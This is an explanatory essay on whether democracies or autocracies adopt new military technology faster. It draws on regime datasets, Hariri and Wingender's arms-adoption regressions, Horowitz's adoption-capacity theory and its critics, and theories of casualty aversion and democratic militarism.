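# Does Regime Type Predict How Fast States Adopt Military Technology?

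## What regime type, adoption and speed mean

Regime type is the kind of political system a state has. Political scientists use the term mostly to distinguish democracies from autocracies. An autocracy here is any state that is not a democracy, such as a one-party state like China, a military junta, a ruling monarchy, or a dictatorship built around one man. Whether this difference affects military power is an old question. A narrower question is which kind of government gets new weapons into its forces sooner, and which gets more out of them.

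Some argue that autocracies adopt military technology faster because nobody can block the ruler, who can choose and fund a programme and order the army to adopt it without asking a legislature or answering hostile newspapers. According to The National Interest's *Does Great-Power Competition Favor Autocracies?*, many observers fear that authoritarian rule gives China and Russia an advantage that could prove decisive.

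The opposing view is that democracies are faster because they are richer, more open to foreign ideas and suppliers, and better at noticing and correcting their mistakes. The political scientist Matthew Kroenig writes in *The Return of Great Power Rivalry* that they have "a built-in advantage" in the contest for world leadership. *Misunderestimating China*, a review in Law & Liberty, quotes him as saying that democracies are often slow to agree that they have a problem. Kroenig thinks this slowness helps them avoid errors, and that once they agree, they can mass resources as well as any autocracy.

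These views conflict less often than their holders suppose, because they concern different parts of adoption. The argument from unchecked power is about the decision to buy, while the argument from error correction is mostly about what happens afterwards, when someone has to report a new weapon's faults to senior officers. Wealth affects how many weapons a state acquires. An autocracy could decide first and a democracy could still end up with more of the weapon and better crews, and both sides would then claim the case as support. A test therefore has to define both "democracy" and "fast", and researchers define each in several ways.

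### Sorting states by regime

The simplest measure of regime type classifies each country in each year as a democracy or not. In *A Complete Dataset of Political Regimes, 1800-2007*, Boix, Miller and Rosato count a country as a democracy only if it meets three conditions. Popular elections must choose the executive, directly or indirectly, and the executive must answer to the voters or to a legislature. The elections must be free and fair. A majority of adult men must have the right to vote.

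Boix and colleagues count Imperial Germany as authoritarian until 1919 because its chancellor answered only to the emperor, even though it had competitive elections and votes for all men. Britain had met their conditions on elections since 1832, but only one man in three could vote after the reform of 1867. They count it as democratic from 1885, the year after a further reform gave the vote to most men. They set the suffrage requirement low on purpose, because if it included votes for women, no country could qualify before New Zealand in 1893, and there would be almost no democracies to study before the First World War.

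A yes-or-no measure of democracy hides differences between regimes. In 1900, for example, it puts imperial Germany, whose parliament had to approve the money for the Kaiser's battleships, in the same category as tsarist Russia, which had no national parliament. Graded scales try to keep such differences. *The Polity Project*, from the Center for Systemic Peace, describes the best-known one, Polity, as a 21-point score from -10 (hereditary monarchy) to +10 (consolidated democracy). States at +6 or above count as democracies, those at -6 or below as autocracies, and those in between as mixed. The other common scale is the Liberal Democracy Index from Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a University of Gothenburg project that draws on more than 4,200 scholars and country experts. The index runs from 0 to 1 and combines the quality of elections with civil liberties, the rule of law and checks on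 the executive.

Many different political systems can receive the same graded score. If states with higher Polity scores adopt a weapon sooner, a researcher cannot tell from the score alone whether elections or limits on the executive were responsible. Coders also disagree about the middle of the scale. Boix and colleagues count about 50 percent of country-years with a Polity score of 5 as democratic, while Cheibub, Gandhi and Vreeland, who built a rival yes-or-no measure, count about 77 percent.

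Agreement looks better across all countries. Boix and colleagues compared six such measures and found that any two agreed on 89 to 96 percent of country-years. But the measures disagree about some large military powers. According to The Loop's *Before categorising autocracies, we need to count them accurately*, datasets conflict on whether Russia was a dictatorship under Boris Yeltsin between 1994 and 1999, and Polity's coders rated Russia more democratic in Vladimir Putin's first years than under Yeltsin.

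The United States is now a disputed case too. *Democracy Report 2026*, V-Dem's annual survey (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026), does not class it as a liberal democracy, for the first time in more than fifty years. V-Dem still classes it as an electoral democracy because its elections are free and fair, as Verfassungsblog's *Losing Liberal Democracy* (2026) notes. The Center for Systemic Peace went further, scoring the country at 0 from 20 January 2025 and declaring it "no longer considered a democracy". Treating American and Chinese weapons programmes of the past two years as a contest of democracy against autocracy therefore means accepting V-Dem's classification over the Center's.

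Scholars also classify autocracies by who can restrain the leader. In a one-party state, senior party officials can, and in a junta, other officers can. In a personalist dictatorship, one leader controls policy, appointments and the security forces, and neither the party nor the army can restrain him.

The Soviet Union shows why the classes matter. It is a "no" on a yes-or-no measure under every leader and sits near the autocratic end of Polity's scale throughout, yet the leader's power changed a great deal. According to *The USSR: Oligarchy or Dictatorship?*, Joseph Stalin took many years to gain complete control after he became general secretary in 1922, and only with the purges of 1936 to 1938 did he get rid of everyone who might oppose him. From then until his death in 1953, the country fits the definition of a personalist dictatorship. Nikita Khrushchev never had that much power, because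 the party could check him. His opponents in the leadership nearly defeated him in 1957, and his colleagues removed him in 1964.

A dataset that gives the whole Soviet period one label therefore mixes two systems. The first Soviet jets and the first Soviet atomic bomb both date from Stalin's last years. The distinction is useful in research on nuclear weapons, where some scholars link personalist rule to the decision to seek the bomb.

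### From invention to effective use

Speed can be measured at any of at least four stages, and a state can be early at one and late at the next. Invention is the making of a device that works. Adoption comes in the first year that the device is part of a state's regular armament. Fielding at scale comes when enough units have it to affect operations, which can take years more. Effective use means getting the intended military result, which requires training, doctrine (an army's agreed way of fighting) and an organisation that suits the weapon.

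Britain, for example, was the first to send tanks into battle, in 1916. In 1940 France had more tanks than Germany, many of them better armoured, but lost in six weeks to an army that massed radio-equipped tanks in dedicated divisions. Britain and France, both democracies, led in first use and in numbers, while Germany, a personalist dictatorship, led in organizing its forces around the tank, at least in that campaign.

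Tsarist Russia, by contrast, was an autocracy that adopted late but fielded quickly. It adopted a modern magazine rifle in 1891, after other powers had theirs, then made two million within five years, enough for every soldier. The same army still lost to Japan in 1905, though rifles were hardly the main reason.

Most of the cross-national evidence is about adoption, because adoption can be dated. Hariri and Wingender (2025) compiled the fullest record of adoption dates in *Arms Diffusion, War, and Repression*, which traces 29 kinds of weapon, from the flintlock musket to the armed drone, through all but the smallest states from 1816 to 2023. The version in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, *Introducing the COW Arms Technology Data, 1816–2023* (2026), has 31. Hariri and Wingender leave out prototypes and test pieces from manufacturers. They record whether a state had a weapon in a given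 year but not how many it had, since sources before the twentieth century seldom give quantities. Their definition excludes doctrine and training.

They justify ignoring numbers by arguing that armies like standard equipment, so the old weapon soon disappears once adoption begins. They give the example of the Russian rifle and also mention the Royal Navy, whose board ordered copper plating for its first large warships in 1779 and had covered every hull in the fleet by 1786. In that year, only 3 percent of the merchant ships on Lloyd's register had copper plating. This comparison weakens the argument from unchecked power a little, because armed forces are hierarchies under every kind of government. A democracy's general staff can order one rifle for all its soldiers just as a dictator's can. If regime type slows adoption, it probably does so above the level of the service, where politicians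 decide on money and priorities.

However, the defence works better for rifles than for jets. This dataset records a country with one squadron of modern fighters the same way as a country with fifty, so it leaves out the difference in numbers that the argument about wealth predicts.

The usual measure of speed is the adoption lag, the number of years between a technology's first adoption anywhere and its adoption by a given state. For example, France was the first state to adopt artillery whose barrels slide back on the carriage when they fire, so that the crew need not push the gun back into place and aim again after each shot. It adopted its 75-millimetre field gun in 1898. Germany adopted a Krupp gun of the same type in 1904, so Germany's lag is six years and France's is zero.

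France was then a republic and Germany, by the definition above, an autocracy, so the comparison fits the democratic argument, but it is only one pair. Prussia and then Germany led the world in arms technology for much of the nineteenth century, according to Hariri and Wingender, and the countries closest to the technological frontier had average lags of five to ten years over the two centuries because different countries led at different times. A six-year delay was therefore ordinary. The six-year figure also doesn't show how many French batteries had the new gun in 1899 or which army handled its guns better in 1914.

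A state that never adopts a weapon has no adoption lag to measure. Researchers can drop such states, but that removes the slowest cases from the sample. They can instead assign them an arbitrary long lag, such as fifty years, but some small countries go without tanks or fighters because they rely on allies or remoteness for their safety, and it would be odd to count that as slowness.

### The trouble with comparing countries

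Researchers cannot randomly assign governments to countries, so they compare existing and past countries, usually with a regression. A regression estimates how much an outcome, such as the adoption lag, differs with each of several characteristics of a country. The estimate for each characteristic is its coefficient. Researchers call a coefficient statistically significant when chance alone would seldom produce one so large, by convention less than one time in twenty. A control variable is a characteristic they include because it might otherwise distort the estimate for the one they care about. With national income as a control, the regression in effect compares democracies with autocracies of similar income.

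When the outcome is a yes or a no, such as whether a state has armed drones, studies often report an odds ratio instead. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not. If 20 of 100 democracies and 10 of 100 autocracies acquire armed drones, the odds are 20/80, or 0.25, for democracies and 10/90, or 0.11, for autocracies, and the odds ratio is 2.25. If 90 democracies and 80 autocracies acquire them, the odds are 9 and 4, and the ratio is again 2.25. But democracies are twice as likely as autocracies to have drones in the first case and only an eighth more likely in the second, so readers need the underlying rates to interpret an odds ratio.

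Wealth is the most important control here. Boix and colleagues found that richer countries were more likely to be democracies in every five-year period from 1825 to 2005, though the link was much weaker after the Second World War. A study that leaves out income will therefore attribute some effects of wealth to democracy, and in the arms data democracy's apparent lead shrinks once wealth and a few other traits are controlled for. But one argument for a democratic advantage is that free institutions make countries rich. If that is true, controlling for wealth removes one of the ways democracy speeds up adoption, and the result shows only whether democracy helps in other ways.

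Country fixed effects are a stronger remedy for the same problem. They give each country its own baseline, so Germany is compared with itself at other times and not with France. This removes the effect of geography, culture and anything else that stays constant. Technology fixed effects do the same for weapons, so the slow spread of an expensive jet is not compared with the quick spread of a cheap rifle. But with country fixed effects, only countries that changed regime during the period help to estimate the effect of democracy. China has never been a democracy on any of these measures, and the United States has been one on most of them for nearly the whole record, so the two countries whose rivalry prompts much of the current interest contribute almost nothing to that estimate.

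There are also very few great powers. Hariri and Wingender's main comparison of adoption speeds covers about a thousand country-weapon pairs, but most of those countries were buying weapons that others had developed. Only a handful of states have ever been in a position to field a major new weapon first. In Hariri and Wingender's account, Prussia and Germany led for much of the nineteenth century and the United States for most of the twentieth. With one autocracy and one democracy in the lead, no control variable can separate regime type from everything else that differs between the two countries and the two centuries. This is why the field relies so heavily on case studies.

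The last difficulty is that weapons can affect regimes. Advanced arms make it easier to put down a revolt. *Study: Modern arms technologies help autocratic rulers stay in power* (2023), a summary of Hariri and Wingender's earlier research, puts the yearly chance of a transition to democracy about 1.3 percentage points lower in the best-armed autocracies than in the worst-armed. If the yearly chances were, say, 1 percent and 2.3 percent, then after 25 years about 22 percent of the best-armed autocracies would have become democracies, against about 44 percent of the worst-armed. In their 2025 paper the two researchers also found that a popular resistance movement raised the likelihood of democratisation one year later by 15 percentage points in the less well-armed autocracies, and by little or nothing in the better-armed ones. Modern weapons did not protect rulers from military coups.

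Autocracies that arm early tend to survive, while those that arm late are more likely to become democracies and bring their old arsenals with them. This biases comparisons of adoption speed in favour of autocracy. Hariri and Wingender reduce the problem by recording each country's regime in the year a weapon first appeared anywhere, before that weapon could have helped any government stay in power. Weapons a government already had may still have helped it stay in power until then.

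## What predicts early adoption across two centuries

Hariri and Wingender used their adoption dates to test whether democracies or autocracies get new weapons first. Democracies adopted them about four and a half years sooner on average. Most of that lead disappeared when they controlled for wealth, war, material strength and neighbours, and all of it disappeared when they compared each country with itself over time. This is the broadest evidence on the question, but its strength depends on which weapons they counted and how precise their estimates are.

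### Which weapons count

The arms data are now listed in Correlates of War's *Data Sets*, the catalogue of a long-running research project on conflict between states, but Hariri and Wingender began collecting them to study how governments put down revolts at home. This shaped their choice of weapons. They kept conventional weapons that an army can use to attack. They left out naval weapons, which are of no use to landlocked countries, ballistic missiles, which governments rarely use against their own people, and radar and armoured personnel carriers, whose main purpose is not killing. Seven categories remained: small arms, machine guns, artillery, tanks, fighter aircraft, combat helicopters and armed drones.

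Machine guns are more useful than submarines to a ruler who fears his subjects, so if the choice of weapons distorts the comparison, it probably makes autocracies look like faster adopters than they would if the list included warships and radar.

Within each category, Hariri and Wingender counted a new version only if it was much better by some objective measure, such as rate of fire or range, and many states adopted it. The breech-loading rifle, which the soldier loads from the rear of the barrel, qualified easily. It fired three to five times as fast as a muzzle-loader, and a soldier could reload it lying down. Military historians and a Danish army specialist helped draw up the list. Some of them also suggested adding smokeless powder and new kinds of artillery shell, but warned that dates would be hard to find, and Hariri and Wingender left these out.

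The data include only weapons that many states adopted, so weapons that failed are missing. The data therefore record neither the speed nor the poor judgement of a state that rushed into a bad weapon. They can show that a state was late to adopt a good weapon but not that it was wise to skip a poor one, so they cannot test Kroenig's claim that slow democratic decisions prevent mistakes.

Each state has a code for each weapon in each year: 0 if it does not yet have the weapon, 1 if it uses it, and 9 if it has moved on to something better in the same category. France adopted its first effective breech-loading artillery in 1877, so its code for that technology is 0 through 1876, 1 from 1877 to 1897, and 9 from 1898, when the army took up the 75-millimetre gun. A weapon counts whether the army or an armed police force has it. The coding ignores the rare cases in which a state gives up weapons,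 as Costa Rica did when it disbanded its army in 1949.

Hariri and Wingender drew on about 500 sources. Data for the years after 1950 were fairly easy to collect, except for small arms, because existing databases record most arms transfers. For earlier years they used declassified reports on foreign armies written for the British, German and American governments, the sales registers of manufacturers such as Colt and Krupp, newspaper stories about arms deals, and yearbooks. Where they found nothing about the weapons a new state had inherited, they made assumptions. One was that when a state broke up, the part with the old capital kept its level of technology, so they treated Czechia as a continuation of Czechoslovakia and Slovakia as a new state for which they needed separate evidence.

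The data have few gaps for a record of this length. Of 473,309 entries, 0.4 percent are missing, mostly for nineteenth-century Latin America. For 95.5 percent of the 5,320 state-weapon pairs, the researchers know the year of adoption, or know that adoption came before the data begin or had not happened by the time they end. For the rest, they have a range of years, usually shorter than five.

The version of the data that accompanies *Introducing the COW Arms Technology Data, 1816–2023*, published in April 2026, covers 31 technologies in eight categories and now includes ballistic missiles. The regression figures below come from the 2025 paper, which covered 29 technologies and used 25 of them in the regression. Adding two more would therefore probably change the estimates little, unless regime type matters far more for missiles than for rifles and tanks.

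### How weapons spread

New weapons mostly spread along an S-shaped curve. A few states adopt first, most others soon follow, and a few stragglers come last. The breech-loading rifle is the clearest case. Prussia accepted one for service in 1841 and began issuing it to soldiers in 1848, but for years only a few of its allies copied it. Then Prussia beat Denmark in 1864 and Austria in 1866, and by 1870 only a few states still lacked breech-loaders.

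Most governments that ignored the rifle in the 1850s and bought it in the late 1860s had the same political system at both times. They bought it after seeing other armies win with it. How soon a state adopts a weapon like this depends heavily on when someone else proves the weapon's worth in a war. The state's own institutions matter mainly before then, when the evidence is still poor.

Artillery with a recoil mechanism, the first tanks and jet fighters, and armed drones have spread along similar curves, but none reached every state within fifty years. These weapons cost much more than rifles, and many small countries never bought them.

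Hariri and Wingender also mapped each country's average adoption lag, assigning a lag of fifty years to any weapon a country had not adopted by 2023. The fastest group consists of Western Europe, the United States and Russia. Russia was much poorer than the others and an autocracy for nearly all of the period, which suggests that early adoption does not require democracy.

Counting first adopters also doesn't clearly favour either regime type. For fifteen of the weapon types that appeared from the First World War onwards, Hariri and Wingender name the first adopter or adopters. Democracies were first with nine and autocracies with five, and Britain and Nazi Germany both introduced the remaining type, the jet fighter, in 1944. Four of the five autocratic firsts were Soviet: the Polikarpov I-16 fighter in 1934, the T-34 tank in 1940, the T-54 tank in 1948 and the MiG-21 fighter in 1960. The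 fifth was the German assault rifle of 1944.

In this count, no autocracy was first with a weapon type after 1960. The United States was first with five of the six later types and West Germany with the other. This could be because Soviet institutions had begun to fail at innovation, or because the United States was much richer and spent heavily on its forces. Six weapons, five of them from one country, are too few to tell these explanations apart.

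### The regression

To use the whole record, Hariri and Wingender estimated this equation for each country *i* and weapon *j*:

*adoption lag (i, j) = country effect (i) + weapon effect (j) − β × traits (i, j) + error (i, j)*

The weapon and country effects are the fixed effects described earlier, and only the last version of the regression includes the country effect. Because of the minus sign, a positive β means that countries with the trait adopted sooner, and the size of β is the difference in years.

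All five traits are yes-or-no variables. Two concern danger. They record whether the country fought a war with another state within ten years of the weapon's first appearance, and whether a neighbour adopted the weapon in those ten years. Neighbours share a land border or lie within 24 miles of each other by sea. Two more record whether the country's income per head and its material capabilities were above the world median. Material capabilities are an index of population, industry, energy use, and military size and spending. The last records whether the country was a democracy, by Boix and colleagues' measure, in the year the weapon first appeared.

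The table gives the results in years, with the 95 percent interval in brackets. The interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate and contains the values that the data do not rule out at the usual standard. A standard error measures how far an estimate would typically move by chance.

| Trait | On its own | With the other four | With the other four and country fixed effects |
|---|---|---|---|
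| War within ten years | 4.67 (2.4 to 7.0) | 2.80 (0.9 to 4.7) | 2.49 (0.7 to 4.3) |
| Neighbour adopts within ten years | 7.01 (4.3 to 9.7) | 3.86 (1.5 to 6.2) | 3.20 (1.5 to 4.9) |
| Material capabilities above median | 7.31 (5.2 to 9.4) | 4.68 (3.1 to 6.3) | 1.09 (−1.3 to 3.4) |
| Income per head above median | 6.31 (4.2 to 8.5) | 4.45 (2.6 to 6.3) | −0.34 (−2.6 to 1.9) |
| Democracy | 4.45 (1.5 to 7.4) | 1.28 (−1.1 to 3.6) | −0.19 (−3.1 to 2.7) |

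On its own, democracy is associated with adopting a weapon 4.45 years sooner (standard error 1.49). With the other four traits in the regression, the figure falls to 1.28 years (standard error 1.19), a gap chance could easily produce. No other trait loses as large a share of its effect. Hariri and Wingender think this is because democracies are richer and tend to lie closer to Western Europe, where most of the new weapons came from. The first two columns use 1,064 country-weapon pairs and the last uses 1,038.

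Some of the remaining 1.28 years may also come from wealth, because the regression controls for it only crudely, with a yes-or-no variable. A country just above the median income is coded the same as the United States. Democracies are probably concentrated near the top of the richer half, and if so, part of the effect estimated for democracy is due to wealth.

With country fixed effects, the estimate for democracy is −0.19 years, about ten weeks in favour of autocracy, with a standard error of 1.47. This does not prove that regime type is irrelevant. The estimates for income and material capabilities also shrink sharply in this column, but Hariri and Wingender do not conclude that either is unimportant. They explain that countries rarely change their rank on these measures, so there is little variation to measure within each country. The same caution should apply to democracy, since many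 countries never changed regime during the period covered.

In this column, the interval for democracy runs from about three years slower to 2.7 years faster, and that upper end is slightly larger than the estimated effect of being at war. If democracies really did adopt 2.9 years sooner, a study with this standard error would produce a statistically significant difference only about half the time. On this specification, the data do rule out a large general advantage for either side, such as five years or a decade.

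Even that may be a little too confident. Hariri and Wingender report robust standard errors, which allow for some cases varying more than others. In their study of uprisings they also grouped the errors by country, because errors for the same country tend to go in the same direction, but they do not mention doing so for adoption lags. If they did not, the true intervals could be wider.

In the last column, only war and neighbours' adoption still matter. A country at war in the ten years after a weapon appeared got it about two and a half years sooner, and a country whose neighbour adopted it got it about three years sooner. Hariri and Wingender see the neighbour effect as a case of the security dilemma. A government may buy tanks only for defence or to frighten its own citizens, but the government next door can't be sure of that and has to buy tanks too.

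That reading is plausible, but the neighbour variable is weaker evidence than it seems. It records whether a neighbour adopted at any point in the ten years, even after the country itself did. If Belgium adopts a gun in the third year and the Netherlands copies it in the sixth, both count as having a neighbour that adopted, although only the Netherlands was reacting to its neighbour. Neighbours may also buy at the same time because the same salesman visited both. The war variable has a similar weakness, since a war in the ninth year cannot explain a purchase in the second unless the government saw it coming.

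Competition may also affect all states at once. When power is spread among several rivals and none dominates, every government has more reason to fear falling behind. The regression cannot detect this pressure, because the weapon effect absorbs whatever was common to all countries in the period when a weapon spread. It can estimate the effects of war and neighbours only because these differed between countries.

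For each weapon, the regression leaves out every country that never adopted it. Hariri and Wingender say that this choice is not crucial and that the fixed effects reduce the bias it could cause. But if many poor autocracies never bought jets, for example, the regression would compare democracies with only the more eager autocracies. The regression also requires data on a country's income and regime in the year the weapon first appeared, which excludes the many states that became independent later. Colonies that gained independence in the 1960s are therefore left out for the tank and the machine gun, so the sample leans towards old states in Europe and the Americas. As with the whole dataset, an early adoption date doesn't show how many of the weapon a country bought or how well it used them.

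Politics can also affect who will sell arms to a state. Hariri and Wingender cite two studies which found that, during the Cold War, states with different kinds of regime traded fewer arms with each other. That pattern ended with the Cold War. The same studies found that democracies import and export more arms than autocracies. Most countries buy their weapons abroad, and being on good terms with the main suppliers could easily let them adopt a technology several years sooner. For these countries, regime type may matter mostly because it affects who will supply them.

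### Weapons as a help to autocrats

Autocratic rulers fear their own people, which gives them a reason to buy modern arms that elected governments mostly lack. Hariri and Wingender think this fear helps explain why weapons have spread so quickly to poor countries. In *Arms and the Disadvantage of Technological Backwardness*, a Journal of Politics summary of their research, they write that countries outside the West have adopted arms much faster than other new technology since at least 1850. They call the result a coercive imbalance, in which a government has advanced weapons but its society has not yet modernised.

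Countries centuries behind Western Europe in economic and social development are often only decades behind it in arms. *The Perils of Modern Arms*, by Hariri and Wingender, gives steel as an example. Henry Bessemer invented his process for making steel cheaply because he wanted stronger guns. Steel artillery then reached remote parts of the world long before the Bessemer process did, though the process would have done far more for their economies.

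Research on technology in general may not apply to weapons. A new loom or telephone spreads through thousands of firms and households, which may lack money, skills, or permission from a government that fears what they will do with it. A government can adopt a new rifle on its own by buying it for its army. An autocracy where civilian technology spreads slowly could therefore still adopt weapons quickly.

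Hariri and Wingender (2023), in *Jumping the Gun*, tested whether modern arms cause autocracies to last longer, using data on all independent countries from 1820 to 2010. A simple comparison could mislead, because the best-armed autocracies may also have the strongest states, which would survive anyway. In such cases researchers look for an instrument, a variable that affects how well armed a country is but has no other influence on its politics.

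Hariri and Wingender used other countries' weapons, with nearby countries counting for more, as an instrument for a country's own arsenal. A government surrounded by well-armed states tends to arm sooner, for reasons that have little to do with its domestic strength. Using only the variation in arms that this instrument explains, they found that better arms made a transition to democracy less likely. *The Perils of Modern Arms* reports that, among autocracies of similar income, those with more advanced arms than the median were half as likely to democratise as the rest.

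Sen, Maitra and Cameron (2023), in *A Comment on Jumping The Gun*, reran the analysis with the original data and code. They gave less weight to old weapons, since a flintlock should not count as much as a jet. They also left out one country, decade or region at a time. The main results held, though some became less significant when the weights changed.

Sen and colleagues were less sure about the instrument. It works only if nearby weapons affect a country's politics solely through that country's own weapons, and not through other paths such as war or trade. Hariri and Wingender had supported this by showing that the instrument was not correlated with income, trade, wars or militarised disputes. Sen and colleagues shuffled the instrument at random a thousand times and counted how often this produced links as strong as the real ones. It never did for trade or disputes, did once for income,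 and did 21 times for interstate war. This suggests that the instrument is related to all four. They did not have enough computing time for a fuller version of the test, so they present the result as a doubt and not a refutation.

The doubt is reasonable, since well-armed neighbours are a cause of wars, and wars can topple a government or rally people behind it. Still, the claim that tanks and machine guns help a government face down a crowd hardly depends on one instrument. Popular uprisings contributed to two in three successful transitions to democracy between 1820 and 2010, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Modern arms technologies help autocratic rulers stay in power* (2023), and those are the transitions that good weapons can prevent.

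In the regression, autocracies do not adopt these weapons faster than democracies. This is surprising if repression is such a strong motive, especially as Hariri and Wingender chose weapons that a government can use at home. Perhaps the motive matters less for tanks and jets than for rifles, or perhaps its effect is large but something else, such as poorer relations with suppliers, slows autocracies by about as much, leaving an average near zero.

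### Money and organisation

The regression leaves out states that never adopt a weapon, but many of them deliberately chose not to. The political scientist Michael Horowitz's adoption-capacity theory covers these states as well. It is the subject of his 2010 book, *The Diffusion of Military Power*, which was reviewed in Strategic Studies Quarterly.

Horowitz's theory starts when states learn of an innovation, often because somebody has used it in a war. He uses "innovation" to mean a new way of fighting, of which the weapon is only one part. Adopting it takes money and organisational capital, which is the ability of an armed force to change how it trains, promotes and fights. He calls the amount of money required the innovation's financial intensity. A state that has enough of both resources can adopt the innovation. Otherwise, it can ally with a state that has adopted, look for a cheaper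 way to counter the innovation, or give up competing in that field.

The mix of the two demands also affects who gains. When an innovation is expensive but needs little reorganisation, the rich powers extend their lead, and Horowitz puts nuclear weapons in this class. When it needs a lot of reorganisation, the leading power may be at a disadvantage because it is the most committed to the old way of fighting. Horowitz's example is the *Dreadnought*, the British battleship of 1906 that made earlier ones obsolete. It set back the owners of large old fleets more than newcomers such as Germany, which had less to replace.

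Aircraft carriers require both money and organizational change. The ship is very expensive, and it is of little use without aircraft that can land on it and other ships to protect it. Its pilots and deck crews need constant practice. The navy also has to shift power from battleship officers to aviators and plan around air strikes on targets far over the horizon. After the Second World War, some navies acquired carriers but never developed the way of fighting that made them dangerous, and a list of adoption dates would not show the difference between those navies and the United States Navy.

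Most countries didn't try to adopt aircraft carriers. Horowitz found that they much preferred to threaten carriers with submarines and anti-ship missiles, though some relied on an alliance with the United States instead. In an adoption dataset, a country that bought submarines for this purpose would appear slow to adopt carriers, even though it had responded to them quickly and perhaps sensibly.

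Regime type has no direct part in Horowitz's theory. The navies that fought the major carrier battles of the Second World War belonged to the United States, a democracy, and to Japan, where the military dominated the government. If Horowitz is right, adoption depends on how much money a state can raise and how rigid its forces are, and regime type alone determines neither. A political system could still matter indirectly, by making a country richer or its officers more willing to change.

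Rigidity is harder to measure than money. YRIS's *Book Review* lists three measures that Horowitz uses for it. He reads internal documents to see whether a force defines its task broadly or narrowly, checks budgets to see how much it spends on experiments, and measures its age by the years since the state last changed regime or lost a major war, on the theory that old organisations resist change. He then judges how much organisational capital an innovation requires by how much its first adopter had. This is risky, because the first adopter may have had far more flexibility than it needed, or may have succeeded by luck.

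Horowitz also applied his theory to suicide bombing, which costs little money but requires a terrorist group to change its methods and lose trained members. He studied 233 groups, 41 of which adopted the tactic, and found that younger groups were more likely to do so. The sharpest criticism of the theory concerns this finding about age. Gilli and Gilli reanalysed the case in *The spread of military innovations* and concluded that it does not support the theory.

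Their main complaint is about how Horowitz calculated a group's age. He subtracted the year the group was founded from 2006, whether or not it still existed. A group founded in 1983 that lasted one year therefore has an age of 23, and one founded in 2005 that lasted one year has an age of 1, although both were equally young when they chose their tactics. So the variable measures how recently a group began. Of the 41 adopters, 18 began after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when suicide bombing was famous and many new groups formed to fight the United States and its allies. They may have chosen the tactic because of the period in which they formed, regardless of how flexible they were.

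Gilli and Gilli also argued that size is a better measure of rigidity than age, because the business research behind the theory is largely about how big firms struggle with new technology. When they measured rigidity by size, bigger groups were either no less likely than smaller ones to adopt suicide bombing or more likely, whereas the theory predicts that they would be less likely.

Horowitz replied in January 2015 that his critics had misunderstood the theory, which he said draws on a wide range of management research and gives no reason to expect size to matter. He wrote that the theory predicts groups founded before 1981, when modern suicide bombing first appeared, should be less likely to adopt it than groups founded later, because the older groups had already settled into other methods. He also ran new tests, including one that dropped groups that had ceased to exist before 1987. He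 pointed out that his critics' size categories were crude, with groups of 100 and 1,000 members in the same category.

In *Authors' Response to Michael C. Horowitz*, Gilli and Gilli (2015) accepted the point about categories but held their position on age, where they had the stronger argument. A split at 1981 still cannot separate flexible groups from groups that simply grew up with the tactic around them. They also quoted a footnote from Horowitz's earlier article, in which he suggested that size might reduce adoption and said he lacked the data to test this.

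Gilli and Gilli's other, more basic objection is that Horowitz assumed all the groups had a reason to consider suicide attacks, so he counted each group that did not use them as unable to. They think many had no need to. They argue that groups turn to suicide bombing when the enemy is too well protected for ordinary attacks, and they found it more common against countries whose armies had more armoured vehicles per soldier. Horowitz objected that the typical target is a police station or a base, and that tanks do not show how well a state guards those. Gilli and Gilli replied that no better measure existed, and that 76.7 percent of suicide attacks were against military, police or political targets, which are usually well guarded.

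Gilli and Gilli agree that organisation matters to armed forces in general, and they used Horowitz's ideas in their own work on drones. The dispute over terrorists does not refute his account of carriers, which rests on historical evidence rather than a regression. But his measure for states also confuses ability with motive. A country that has just lost a major war scores as young and therefore flexible, and it also has a strong reason to want better weapons. If it then adopts something early, the score cannot show whether its army had become more adaptable or its government was more afraid.

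Regime change raises a similar difficulty. On Horowitz's measure, a state becomes young again whenever its political system changes, whether toward dictatorship or away from it. Germany would count as young after 1918 and again after 1933. Because Hariri and Wingender's regression uses country fixed effects, its estimate for democracy comes entirely from countries that changed regime. If upheaval itself makes armies more open to change, a country might adopt faster both after becoming a democracy and after ceasing to be one. The two effects would cancel out, and democracy would appear to have no effect.

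## How voters, lawmakers and procurement rules affect adoption

Democracy could also have no average effect on adoption because some of its features speed adoption and others slow it. Elected leaders who fear casualties have a reason to buy machines that keep soldiers out of danger. But voters may prefer pensions to weapons, and lawmakers attach audits, tests and competition rules to the money they grant. The evidence for some of these effects is stronger than for others.

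### Machines in place of soldiers

A capital-intensive army spends a lot on equipment for each soldier, so it needs fewer soldiers for the same fighting power. Sauer and Schörnig (2012), in *Killer drones*, give two reasons why democracies should prefer such armies. Leaders who must win elections lose support as casualties mount, and liberal societies value individual life highly. But voters accept heavy losses when they believe national survival is at stake, and lose patience mostly in wars their country could have avoided. Dislike of casualties should therefore speed up purchases of weapons for interventions abroad more than purchases of weapons for defending the border.

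If elected leaders plan ahead, this preference should show in how they prepare for war in peacetime. Democracies do tend to have capital-intensive forces, but wealth could also explain this. Rich countries have high wages and plentiful capital, so their militaries would buy more machines and hire fewer soldiers under any government. Erik Gartzke's *Democracy and the Preparation for War* (2001) attributed the pattern mainly to countries' relative supplies of capital and labour. That fits Hariri and Wingender's regression, in which democracies' lead shrinks once income is controlled for.

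Voters also do not share the cost of defence equally, and the political scientist Jonathan Caverley builds a theory on this in *Democratic Militarism*. It concerns the median voter, who has as many citizens richer than them as poorer, and whose vote decides an election about taxes and spending. If everyone pays the same tax rate, a citizen with income *y* pays *y/ȳ* dollars for each dollar per head that the state spends on defence, where *ȳ* is the average income. In a country of five people who earn 20, 30, 40, 60 and 150, the average is 60 and the median is 40, so the median voter pays 67 cents. If the incomes become 15, 20, 30, 55 and 180, the average is still 60 but the median falls to 30, so the median voter pays 50 cents.

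Conscription does not reduce the median voter's burden in this way, because the voter's own family faces the danger. As inequality rises, the median voter should therefore want more defence, in the form of equipment. The Monkey Cage's *Income Inequality and Democratic Militarism* (2013) quotes the prediction that democracies will build "larger, highly capitalized militaries" as wealth becomes more unequal.

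Caverley's evidence includes the French war in Algeria. France had 180,000 soldiers there at the end of 1955 and 450,000 by 1957, while annual spending on the war rose from $137 million to $1.1 billion. Spending per soldier roughly tripled, from about $760 to $2,400, but these figures overstate the increase because the 1955 spending covered a force that was still arriving. France sent conscripts, but it exempted much of the middle class and kept most conscripts away from the fighting. *The Political Economy of Democratic Militarism*, an earlier paper of Caverley's, reports that opinion surveys from several democracies match the theory's prediction about relative wealth.

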